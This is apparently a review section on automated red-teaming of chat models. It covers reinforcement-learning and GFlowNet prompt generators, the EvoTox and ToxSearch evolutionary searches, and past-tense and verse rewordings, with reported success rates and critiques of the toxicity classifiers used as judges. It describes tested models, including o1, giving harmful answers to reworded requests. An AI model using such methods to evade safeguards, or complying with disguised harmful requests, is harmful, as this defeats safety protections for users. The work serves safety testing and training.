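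Neither term rewards natural English, and many of the resulting prompts repeat words awkwardly. The repetition may have helped the attack or may only be a by-product of the training.

### The toxicity experiment

Casper and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters and no safety training. The experiment therefore tested whether a generator could steer a model towards toxic text, but not whether it could get past a refusal.

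The team sampled 80,000 sentences from the model without any prompt. A ready-made toxicity classifier labelled them instead of people, marking a sentence as toxic if it gave a probability of at least 0.1. Even with this low threshold, fewer than 1% of the sentences were marked toxic. To balance the training data, the team paraphrased the toxic sentences with an automatic tool. Redwood's experience suggests that some of these paraphrases will have lost their toxicity, though here no filter favoured the ones that had. The five classifiers agreed with the ready-made one on over 99% of non-toxic sentences and 76% of toxic ones.

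Casper and colleagues then trained two prompt generators independently. On average, 31% of the completions elicited by the generators' prompts counted as toxic. The prompts were mostly about men, women, homosexuality and the police, and were milder than the completions.

When the team removed the diversity term, the generator wrote almost nothing but "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic. Gopher's questions about invisibility, by contrast, had worked. The five classifiers may have given this gibberish a high score when the ready-made classifier did not, or training may have settled on it before finding anything better. The reported results fit both explanations. Either way, the diversity term did more than add variety, since the attack failed without it.

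### The same classifier as teacher and yardstick

The generator was trained against five classifiers that had learned from the ready-made classifier's labels, and the ready-made classifier also measured the result. The generator's success on the original classifier shows that it wasn't merely exploiting quirks of the five, but any mistake they had inherited would raise both the reward and the measured success. Suppose the original tended to mark harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. The five would learn to do the same, the generator would learn to write prompts about gay people, and the original would count the harmless completions as successes.

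The paper prints ten flagged completions, chosen at random. Several are plainly hateful, but a few are hardly toxic, such as one that calls an idea "a silly notion". So the 31% reflects a real effect but probably overstates it. The comparison with the unprompted 1% also favors the method, because unprompted sentences can be about anything, and ordinary human prompts about gender and the police might have raised the rate too.

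In a second experiment, Casper and colleagues tried to elicit false statements from GPT-3, and measured success with the same classifiers that supplied the reward. They paid people to label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and trained classifiers on these labels. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims, and on labels from ChatGPT.

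| Source of the labels | Ordinary outputs classed as false | Outputs under generated prompts classed as false | What the outputs looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 74% | Political claims, some resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abusive and violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 76% | Abusive text or code-like nonsense |

Judged only by their scores, all three attacks succeeded, but the highest-scoring one elicited no noticeable tendency towards falsehood. A classifier trained on CREAK has only two categories, so it has to put text that makes no claim into one of them. The human labellers and ChatGPT both had a third category for such text, but the generator could still fool the classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels. ChatGPT had agreed with the human labellers on only 54% of the statements.

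An attacker can also train without a reward classifier. In *Atoxia*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) started from a given toxic answer and rewarded their attacker according to the probability that the target model assigned to that answer. They still needed a judge to measure success. A single attempt against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 39% of the time according to a keyword check and 13.5% according to GPT-4o.

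### Rewarding prompts unlike any before

The diversity term in Casper and colleagues' reward compares prompts only within a batch. A generator could therefore find one varied set of prompts and repeat it in every batch. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead compared each prompt with every prompt the generator had written since training began, so that a repeated success lost value. Their reward has four parts:

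reward = toxicity − β × (departure from natural language) + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × novelty

The second part is again a KL penalty, measured against an ordinary pretrained language model. Gibberish is very improbable under that model, so the penalty keeps the generator from producing strings that no user would type. It can't ensure variety by itself. When Hong and colleagues raised β, the prompts became more varied but less effective, because the generator stayed close to a model that is bad at attacks. The randomness part rewards the generator for spreading its probability over many prompts. The novelty part has two components, one for overlap in runs of words and one for similarity of meaning.

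Hong and colleagues report their gains as curves rather than a single number. When the target was plain GPT-2, the curiosity-driven generator elicited about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, with more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also elicited toxic responses more often. It also beat a version of Casper and colleagues' method, but that comparison is doubtful because Hong and colleagues describe that method's diversity term as applying to the target's responses, whereas Casper and colleagues applied it to the prompts.

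A generator with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B, a chat model with extensive safety training, to give replies the classifier labeled toxic. But the four replies printed in the main text are polite and harmless. When one prompt asked "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?", the model explained that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier scored that reply 94% for toxicity. Some of the other replies may have been toxic, but the count of 196 isn't reliable.

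### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the prompt with the highest reward, and a novelty bonus pulls against that aim. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed the aim itself. They trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which should produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

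p(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If one prompt has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 1, the attacker should write the first three times as often and still write the second. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the attacker learns an estimate of Z during training, which minimizes

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

This is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z. The reward multiplies toxicity by naturalness:

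R(x) = H(x)^(1/β) × N(x)^(1/γ)

H(x) is a geometric average of the toxicity probabilities for several responses to the prompt. N(x) is the probability of the prompt under the original language model and serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. Without N(x), the attacker could get high scores with garbled prompts that a simple filter would catch.

The exponents are hard to set. If two equally natural prompts have toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.5, a β of 1 means the attacker should write the first 1.8 times as often as the second. With a β of 0.1, the attacker should write the first 1.8^10, or about 357, times as often, which is almost the same as writing only the best prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the prompts from training that scored well on both toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original model to imitate them all equally. This took about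 two hours, compared with more than a day and a half for the first stage.

They tested each attacker against Gemma 2B, the model it had trained on, and then sent the same prompts to Llama 3 70B.

| Attacker | Toxic responses from Gemma 2B | Toxic responses from Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 13% |
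| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 52% |

Plain reinforcement learning had again converged on nearly identical prompts, and the one trick it found did not work against Llama 3. The curiosity-driven attacker also found no successful prompts against Llama 2 7B, the model from which Hong and colleagues' 196 prompts had reportedly drawn toxic responses. Lee and colleagues used a different judge, Llama Guard, so their result fits the suspicion that many of the 196 were false alarms, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Their own two-stage attacker drew toxic responses from Llama 2 with 63% of its prompts.

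### Safety tuning on the found prompts

Lee and colleagues then used the prompts they had found as training data. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods and had Gemma 2B write a refusal to each one. They fine-tuned six copies of the model, each on the prompts from one method, and attacked every copy with the prompts from all six methods.

The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and none of the other five copies could withstand the two-stage GFlowNet. We would expect this if variety in the training prompts matters, because a model that learns to refuse a thousand versions of one question learns little about refusing other questions.

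Lee and colleagues also found that scores on six standard tests barely changed, but those tests measure knowledge and reasoning and would barely detect a rise in refusals of harmless requests. Llama Guard both supplied the reward and scored the results, as the toxicity classifier had for Casper and colleagues. The attack prompts came from generators trained on the original Gemma, so the results don't show how quickly a new generator would find prompts that work on the retrained copies.

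### Newer attackers

Work since 2025 has used these attackers as baselines and found that they too collapse onto a narrow range of attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) show three sample prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, all of which ask, in different words, how to find out where somebody lives. To counter this, they train the target at regular intervals to refuse everything found so far, which removes the reward for familiar attacks, and then restart the attacker from its original state. At the end, they train a fresh copy of the target on the attacks found in all rounds.

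Yun and colleagues tested this on four small chat models. On average, 40% of attack prompts failed to draw a harmful response before safety tuning. The share was 83% after tuning on curiosity-driven prompts, 91% after tuning on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, and 99.7% with the new method, which added only 6% to the training time. The 99.7% figure applies to attacks from this family of methods, as judged by a version of Llama Guard. Perez and colleagues had suggested going further and training the attacker and target together, as GPT-Red later did.

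In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) traced part of the collapse to the estimate of Z, which is often wrong and makes training unstable. They removed the need for this estimate by comparing prompts in pairs, since an attacker should write a prompt with twice the reward of another twice as often, whatever Z is. They also ignored pairs with nearly equal rewards, because such small differences are mostly noise.

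To measure variety, they had each attacker write 1,024 prompts, grouped the successful ones by similarity of meaning, and counted the groups. The comparison includes Rainbow Teaming, which repeatedly alters prompts from an archive instead of training a generator. (ToxSearch, which evolves prompts towards a higher toxicity score, is also a search of this general kind.)

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks |
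|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Curiosity-driven | 37% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The attackers in the first and last rows have almost the same success rate, but one found 3 distinct attacks and the other found 134. The success rate alone doesn't show this difference. The exact counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to share a group.

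Much of the gain came from a better way of keeping the prompts natural. Toxicity classifiers tend to give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3 instead of zero, so with no restriction on language, the attackers produced gibberish for that small, reliable reward and found no successful attacks. With the usual penalty, the older GFlowNet found 14 distinct attacks, but the penalty also discouraged prompts that were unusual but readable. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with a cut-off that cancels the reward if a prompt's least probable words are too improbable. That change alone raised the count from 14 to 67. Pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

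Kwon and colleagues' more varied attacker again did better after the target was retrained. It still succeeded with 23% of its prompts after the target had learned to refuse the older GFlowNet's, whereas the older GFlowNet succeeded with 0.03% after the target had learned to refuse prompts from Kwon and colleagues' attacker. The newer attacker's prompts did not carry over as well to other models, succeeding about 15% of the time on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

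The two-stage method of Lee and colleagues also works on newer small models. Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, used it against Gemma 3 4B and reached a 79% success rate, compared with 8% for ordinary fine-tuning alone. What the attacker learned still depended on the reward classifier. Replacing one guard model with another made the English attacks less successful but more varied, and the Turkish attacks more successful but less varied.

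The sample prompts that Ozcam and colleagues print are mostly direct requests, such as one for a fake product review, with no pretext or unusual phrasing. This suggests that the generator mainly found subjects that Gemma would discuss, rather than clever wordings. Training on such prompts can teach a model to refuse requests on new subjects, but it exposes the model to few disguised versions of requests it already refuses.

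## ToxSearch: evolving prompts towards a higher toxicity score

The prompt generators described so far need training, which can take more than a day. An attacker can skip the training and search for prompts directly, by keeping a collection of prompts, rewording them, and building the next round on those that drew the worst responses. This is an evolutionary search, in which the collection is the population, a rewording is a mutation, and a prompt's score is its fitness. In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell (2025) ran such a search for prompts that elicit toxic text, as measured by Google's Perspective API. They used twelve ways of producing new prompts and recorded how often each one succeeded.

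### EvoTox, the forerunner

Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, had already introduced EvoTox, a simpler search that keeps one prompt at a time. In each generation, a rewriter produces five rewordings of that prompt, each meant to make one kind of response more likely: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic. The target answers each rewording in a fresh conversation. Perspective scores each answer in six categories, and the highest of the six is used as the answer's score. If the best rewording scores at least as high as its parent, it replaces the parent. The search ends after ten generations, or 50 tests.

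Corbo and colleagues tested four chat models, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and repeated each search 100 times. EvoTox reached higher toxicity scores than unaltered questions from the collection that supplied its seeds, two other sets of harmful requests, a set of well-known jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN, an earlier evolutionary attack. In every comparison, a randomly chosen EvoTox run had more than a 90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen run of the other method. A version of the model Vicuna without safety training produced more effective rewordings than the target models did when they reworded prompts for themselves, probably because safety training restricts what a rewriter will produce.

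Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists then rated a sample of responses from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Responses to the seed questions averaged 1.6, and responses to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5. So the search had found text that people, as well as a classifier, consider abusive. But paraphrase alone can't have produced this result. One seed asks how number theory could help someone get past a firewall, and a version that invites a racist answer has to ask about something besides firewalls.

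### One generation of ToxSearch

ToxSearch keeps many prompts at once. It looks for the prompt p that maximizes

F(p) = toxicity score of M(p)

where M(p) is the target model's response. ToxSearch scores only one response per prompt, so luck affects every score. A generation has five steps.

1. **Sort the population.** Let S be the best score so far. Prompts that score at least 70% of S are elite. ToxSearch removes those that score 3% of S or less, and the rest are non-elite.
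2. **Choose parents.** Normally these are one elite and one non-elite prompt, picked at random. If five generations have passed without a new best score, the search takes one elite and two non-elites, to add variety. If the average score has been falling, it takes two elites and one non-elite.
3. **Produce variants.** The rewriter applies ten kinds of rewording to each parent and two kinds of recombination to each pair of parents. That makes up to 22 new prompts from two parents, or 36 from three.
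4. **Score them.** The target answers each valid new prompt, and Perspective scores the answer.
5. **Update the population.** The new prompts join the old ones, and the search recalculates both thresholds from the new best score.

Several of the rewordings change a single word, with the rewriter either replacing it with a synonym or antonym or filling in a word that the program has blanked out. Back-translation puts the prompt into Hindi and then back into English. Other rewordings paraphrase the whole prompt, negate it, change its style, add typing errors, or insert a harmful concept such as discrimination. The last of the ten, which Shelar and Desell took from EvoTox, shows the rewriter the ten best prompts so far with their scores and asks for another. One of the two recombinations joins similar sentences from both parents, and the other asks the rewriter to combine the parents into one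 question.

Shelar and Desell set the thresholds relative to the best score because early versions with a fixed population size had quickly settled on one topic and found no toxic responses, a case of mode collapse. With a relative threshold, prompts on a second topic remain elite as long as they score within 30% of the best. They also report removing non-elites during the runs because so many low-scoring prompts diluted the search. They do not explain how they then selected the non-elite parents that their rules require.

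For a harmless example, suppose that the target avoids the subject of pancakes and that a classifier scores each response from 0 to 1 for how much it is about pancakes. The population has four prompts:

- "What can I cook with flour, milk and eggs?" (0.40)
- "What do Canadians eat for breakfast?" (0.30)
- "How do I use up old milk?" (0.10)
- "How do I clean a frying pan?" (0.01)

The best score is 0.40, so the elite threshold is 0.28 and the removal threshold is 0.012. The first two prompts are elite, and the frying pan question goes. The search picks the flour question and the milk question as parents. These are four of the variants it might produce:

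| New prompt | How it arose | Score | Change from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What can I fry with flour, milk and eggs?" | Word substitution | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| "What can one prepare from flour, milk and eggs?" | Back-translation | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| "What should I do with milk before it spoils?" | Paraphrase | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| "What can I cook with eggs and old milk?" | Recombination | 0.20 | −0.05 (from the parents' average) |

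The average change is slightly negative, but the best score has risen to 0.50. The elite threshold is now 0.35, so the breakfast question drops out of the elite and the back-translation barely qualifies.

### Which rewordings helped

Shelar and Desell drew 100 questions from two collections of harmful questions and used the same 100 every time. A heavily compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B was both the rewriter and the target. They ran the search ten times, for 50 generations each.

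The table below gives the averages for ten of the twelve operators. A prompt counts as invalid if the rewriter refused to write it, didn't produce a question, or otherwise ignored the instructions.

| Operator | Invalid | Elite, of all attempts | Elite, of valid new prompts | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | −0.06 |
| Synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | −0.06 |
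| Blanked-out word | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% | −0.06 |
| Negation | 18.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% | −0.07 |
| Back-translation | 20.1% | 4.4% | 5.5% | −0.08 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | −0.07 |
| Typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% | −0.07 |
| Fusing two parents | 55.7% | 2.1% | 4.6% | −0.06 |
| Joining similar sentences | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.7% | −0.06 |
| Imitating the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | −0.18 |

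Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes, negation and back-translation work best when the number of attempts is limited. Synonym replacement produced elite prompts about twice as often as paraphrasing, but most of that advantage comes from the rewriter, Llama, which returned invalid text for 40% of the paraphrases and only 13% of the synonym replacements. Among valid new prompts, 7.0% of synonym replacements and 5.1% of paraphrases were elite. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Shelar and Desell found significant differences in the invalid rate for 34 of 66 pairs of operators, but in the share of elite prompts for only one pair, the blanked-out word and the joined sentences. Paraphrasing might do as well as word substitution with a rewriter that refuses less often, such as the Vicuna version that Corbo and colleagues used.

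Every operator lowered the score on average. This would happen even if rewording had no effect at all, because parents are partly chosen for their luck. Suppose that responses to a certain kind of prompt score 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. The prompts that happen to draw 0.4 become elite. If the rewriter returned one of them unchanged, the next response would score 0.3 on average, an apparent loss of 0.1. (The large drop for imitation has a further cause: Shelar and Desell compared those prompts with the best of the ten examples, a higher standard than a randomly chosen parent.)

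ToxSearch made progress by keeping the minority of rewordings that raised the score. The changes in score had a standard deviation of about 0.12 for most operators. If they followed a bell curve centered on −0.06, about 31% of rewordings would raise the score, and 9% would raise it by more than 0.1. Some of those gains are luck. ToxSearch had no control in which the original questions got as many attempts as the rewordings. Corbo and colleagues came closer by testing EvoTox against an equal number of unaltered questions, but these were different questions rather than repeats of the same seed.

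### Paraphrases that ask for something else

Shelar and Desell print a sample output for each operator. One parent prompt is a question about whether game theory could help a person avoid being manipulated in a business deal. Its "paraphrase" is about whether game theory could help a person exploit vulnerable people in such a deal. The purpose has changed from self-protection to harm, so by Davis and colleagues' rule these are different requests.

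In Redwood's experiment, the filter favoured paraphrases that no longer mentioned the injury. ToxSearch favours any change that makes the response more toxic, and asking a nastier question is an easy way to do that. It scores only the response, so a variant is not penalised for departing from its seed. Even in the pancake example, the successful substitution narrowed the question from cooking to frying.

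Some operators change a prompt's meaning by design. Negation and antonym replacement can reverse a question, even when they edit only one word, and adding a harmful concept gives it a new subject. Antonym replacement had the highest share of elite prompts of all the word-level edits, but this is weak evidence about whether safety training fails when a request is reworded without changing its meaning.

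Shelar and Desell did not measure how many evolved prompts still made the same request as their seeds. This weakens the claim that slight rewording defeats safety training, though it doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know whether there is any question that makes the model produce abuse.

The drift also limits how a developer could use the prompts for training. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) includes several examples that started from harmless questions. A paraphrase turned a question about controlling one's thoughts through mindfulness meditation into one about manipulating one's emotional state. A synonym replacement changed "vaccinated" to "pollute" in a question about the risk of measles. The new versions sound darker, but they still don't ask for anything harmful. Pairing them with refusals would teach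 a model to refuse harmless questions about meditation or vaccines. Shelar and Desell did not train a model on their prompts in either study, and they released the ToxSearch collection only under controlled access for research.

### What the toxicity score rewards

Perspective defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its developers trained it on online comments from sources such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) warns that Perspective's scores are unlikely to be meaningful for model-written text that differs from such comments in length, topic or style.

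This definition fits the seed questions badly because many of them ask for practical help with doing harm, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that such help can be polite. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Perspective gave consistently low scores to two small chat models' answers about terrorism, drugs and weapons, although human labellers and GPT-4 agreed that the answers were harmful. Adding harmless text to a response also tended to lower its score.

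A search that maximizes this score will drop a prompt that gets polite help with a crime and keep one that gets an insult. AutoDAN, for example, looks for prompts that make the model start by agreeing to help. In Corbo and colleagues' experiment, the targets refused its prompts less often than those of any other method, but the responses it elicited scored much lower for toxicity than EvoTox's. Corbo and colleagues count this in EvoTox's favour, but AutoDAN may have elicited a different kind of harmful output. Similarly, *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that attacks on DeepMath-Zero often succeeded although the model's toxicity scores stayed relatively low in every category.

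Perspective also rates harmless text as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, and they report that its scores depend heavily on surface features. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and researchers have found that Perspective flags replies to hate speech as hateful. Corbo and colleagues found that the racist and homophobic instructions produced the winning reworded prompt most often, and they call racism and homophobia the most common weaknesses of the models they tested. A classifier that reacts to any mention of race or sexuality could produce some of that pattern by itself, but the therapists' ratings suggest that much of the abuse was real.

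Long responses are also a problem because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A chat model's answer can easily be several times that long, and any abuse after the first 501 characters does not affect the score.

It is also hard to say how bad a given score is. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) treats scores above 0.7 as clearly harmful, those from 0.3 to 0.7 as probably harmful, and those below 0.3 as generally benign. The elite prompts from Shelar and Desell's ten runs scored between 0.28 and 0.60, so none reached the top band. But these cut-offs are conventions, and Hartmann and colleagues stress that the score does not measure severity. In Corbo and colleagues' preliminary tests, EvoTox's average score levelled off at about 0.35, yet the therapists rated its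 final responses between "very" and "extremely" toxic. Text with a middling score may therefore be seriously abusive, and someone has to read the responses to find out.

Nobody will be able to repeat the original experiment after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service. Google has also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts from a standard collection as toxic. To preserve a reference point, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

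### Sending the prompts to other models

Shelar and Desell sent each of the 437 distinct elite prompts from their ten runs once to six other models. They identified refusals by searching for typical phrases.

| Model | Average toxicity score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
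| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

The average score fell by between 30% and 54%, though some prompts still scored above 0.40 on several of the other models, and one reached 0.543. According to the paper's introduction and conclusion, the prompts transferred best within the Llama family. The figures contradict this, since Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest average and both other Llama models scored below Qwen and Mistral.

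The low averages for the two Llama 3.2 models may be due mostly to refusals. If refusals by the 3B model scored 0.05 on average, its remaining responses would have averaged about 0.24, the same as Qwen's. Shelar and Desell believe the remaining responses were also milder, but they don't give separate averages for them.

Some of the apparent loss in transfer would occur even if the model stayed the same. The 437 prompts were selected because they scored well on Llama 3.1 8B, and where a prompt had several scores, Shelar and Desell kept the highest. Llama's average appears to come from these selected scores, whereas the other models each responded only once to each prompt. Running the prompts on Llama again would probably have given a lower average, which would be the right one to compare with the other models' averages.

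The comparison also needs the original questions' scores. If the 100 seeds already averaged 0.20 on Qwen, the search added only 0.04 there, but if they averaged 0.05, it added 0.19. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) subtracted the success rate of the plain requests from that of the same requests with an attack attached. They mostly studied strings of text, often nonsensical, that an attacker adds to a request. Measured this way, attacks carried over poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models, and hardly at all to models whose safety training had used people's preferences between responses. This was also true of AutoDAN's readable prompts. In tests with the nonsensical strings, success on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't carry over to the 13-billion version, or the other way round. Practising on a relative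 of the target model may therefore help an attacker less than one might expect.

All seven models in the ToxSearch experiment have nine billion parameters or fewer, and anyone can download them. EvoTox's results on DeepSeek-V3 show that this kind of search can also work on a much larger model. Neither experiment included the leading companies' closed models or a guard model that might have blocked the prompts before they reached the target.

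### Keeping separate groups of prompts

Relative thresholds reduced the tendency to settle on one topic but did not eliminate it. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) introduced ToxSearch-S, which divides the population of prompts into groups that develop side by side. This is called speciation, after the way species form in nature.

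Each group has a leader, its highest-scoring prompt. A new prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the leader, by a distance that combines two measures:

distance = 0.7 × (difference in meaning) + 0.3 × (difference in toxicity profile)

The first part compares embeddings of the two prompts. The second compares their responses, using eight Perspective scores for each. Prompts that fit no group go into a reserve and may start a new group. A group can have at most 25 members, and after seven generations without progress, the search stops choosing parents from it. ToxSearch-S also multiplies the score by 0.85 when a response looks like a refusal. The original search had no such penalty, and 25 of its 437 elite prompts counted as refused on the source model, perhaps because a refusal that names the abuse can still score fairly high.

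Over five runs, the version with groups reached a peak score of about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the version without. The ten best prompts had a median score of 0.66 with groups and 0.45 without. The versions hardly differed below the very top, since 95% of prompts scored under 0.30 with groups and under 0.31 without. The version with groups also covered a wider range of topics.

Peak scores are hard to compare reliably because each depends on a single response. The same ungrouped search, with the same main settings, had reached 0.60 over ten runs in the 2025 experiment, so 0.47 looks low for the older method. The ToxSearch-S paper also mentions a score of 1.0 for the grouped version without reconciling it with the 0.73. Both versions ran for 50 generations, but they may not have tested the same number of prompts, and testing more prompts gives more chances of a high peak. Shelar and Desell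 describe the ToxSearch-S results as preliminary.

Their study of November 2026 is more careful on these points. They ran each version ten times, and every run tested exactly 2,000 prompts, starting from the same 50 seeds. They also replaced Perspective's toxicity score with the "illicit" category of OpenAI's moderation service, which is meant to detect advice on wrongdoing, so the numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The new score is probably better for judging a model's answers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared classifiers on 600 responses labelled by people, and Perspective, with an accuracy below 73%, did worse than OpenAI's service. Like the old score, however, the new one depends on a model that its provider can replace at any time.

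The study compared ToxSearch-S's leader method of grouping prompts with incremental DBSCAN, which links every prompt to its close neighbours and treats each connected cluster as a group. These links can form chains. For example, "How do I make pancakes?" is close to "How do I make crêpes?", which is close to "How do I make crêpe paper?", so DBSCAN can group a question about breakfast with one about party decorations.

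Shelar and Desell combined each method with two measures of similarity. The first compares embeddings. The second uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and counts two prompts as similar if each implies the other. They averaged the scores of the 50 best prompts in each run, then took the median of these averages over the ten runs.

| How the search formed groups | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
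|---|---|
| Neighbour links, embeddings | 0.80 |
| Neighbour links, implication | 0.80 |
| Leaders, embeddings | 0.69 |
| Leaders, implication | 0.63 |
| No groups (original ToxSearch) | 0.60 |

Linking neighbours appears to beat following leaders, but the runs varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The estimated advantage is 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (95% interval just below zero to 0.32). The study gives no interval for the gap between the grouped versions and the original.

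Grouping also did not keep the best prompts varied. As the search went on, the 50 best prompts became more alike in every version, with or without groups, and neither way of forming groups consistently slowed this. Fixing the categories in advance may help more. Rainbow Teaming did this by keeping the best prompt for each combination of risk category and attack style, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) does the same in its attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

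The version that linked neighbours by implication fits the idea behind ToxSearch-S least well. It hardly kept separate groups, with more than 99% of its grouped prompts in a single group in a typical run, yet it tied for the highest score. Many of its best prompts were variants of a few seeds. In the final populations of its ten runs, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9 came from one question about breaking into a database. The version that linked neighbours by embeddings scored just as well, and its best groups covered far more topics. A developer looking for training data would learn much more from this second collection.

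## Requests in the past tense or in verse, and models trained to refuse them

ToxSearch tests thousands of prompts and builds on the few that score well. Two other studies reached high success rates without search by rewording every request in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about the past. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, turned them into verse. A rewording known in advance should be the easiest kind to train against, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried doing so.

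### The past tense

In the past tense, "Tell me how to make pancakes" might become "How did people make pancakes in the 2010s?" Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection covering ten kinds of harm. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any of them drew a harmful answer.

They used three judges: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a search for refusal phrases. Both language models received the original request and the response. Llama's instructions were stricter because they required specific details that addressed the request.

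| Target model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (GPT-4) | Past tense (Llama 3 70B) | Future tense (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
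| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 57% of the requests after a single past-tense rewording and to 88% within twenty attempts. For most models, the gains began to level off after about ten attempts. If every request had had a 57% chance of succeeding on every attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded within twenty, so the 12% that never did must have been harder than the rest.

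The attack worked on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that requests in the last three categories contain more words that mark them as harmful. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This makes sense because a question about the past can draw out general knowledge but is a poor way to ask for new writing.

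Future-tense questions worked less well than past-tense ones on every model, although the rewriter, the judges and the number of attempts were the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans. Another possible explanation is that questions about the future invite speculation, which contains fewer usable details for a judge to find.

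The two o1 models reason at length before they answer, and they were trained partly to reason about OpenAI's usage policies. They often noted that a request might be harmful, then answered it anyway because it was about history. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found many of these answers less useful to an attacker, for example because the model explained how people write a certain kind of article instead of writing one. The filter that screened prompts before they reached the o1 models blocked 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

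### Verse

Bisconti and colleagues tested 25 models from nine companies. They first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping control. Each poem describes a scene in metaphors and ends with an explicit instruction. The group withheld these poems and published only a harmless stand-in about a baker's oven, which ends by asking how to make a layer cake. Each model answered each poem once, and 62% of the answers counted as unsafe.

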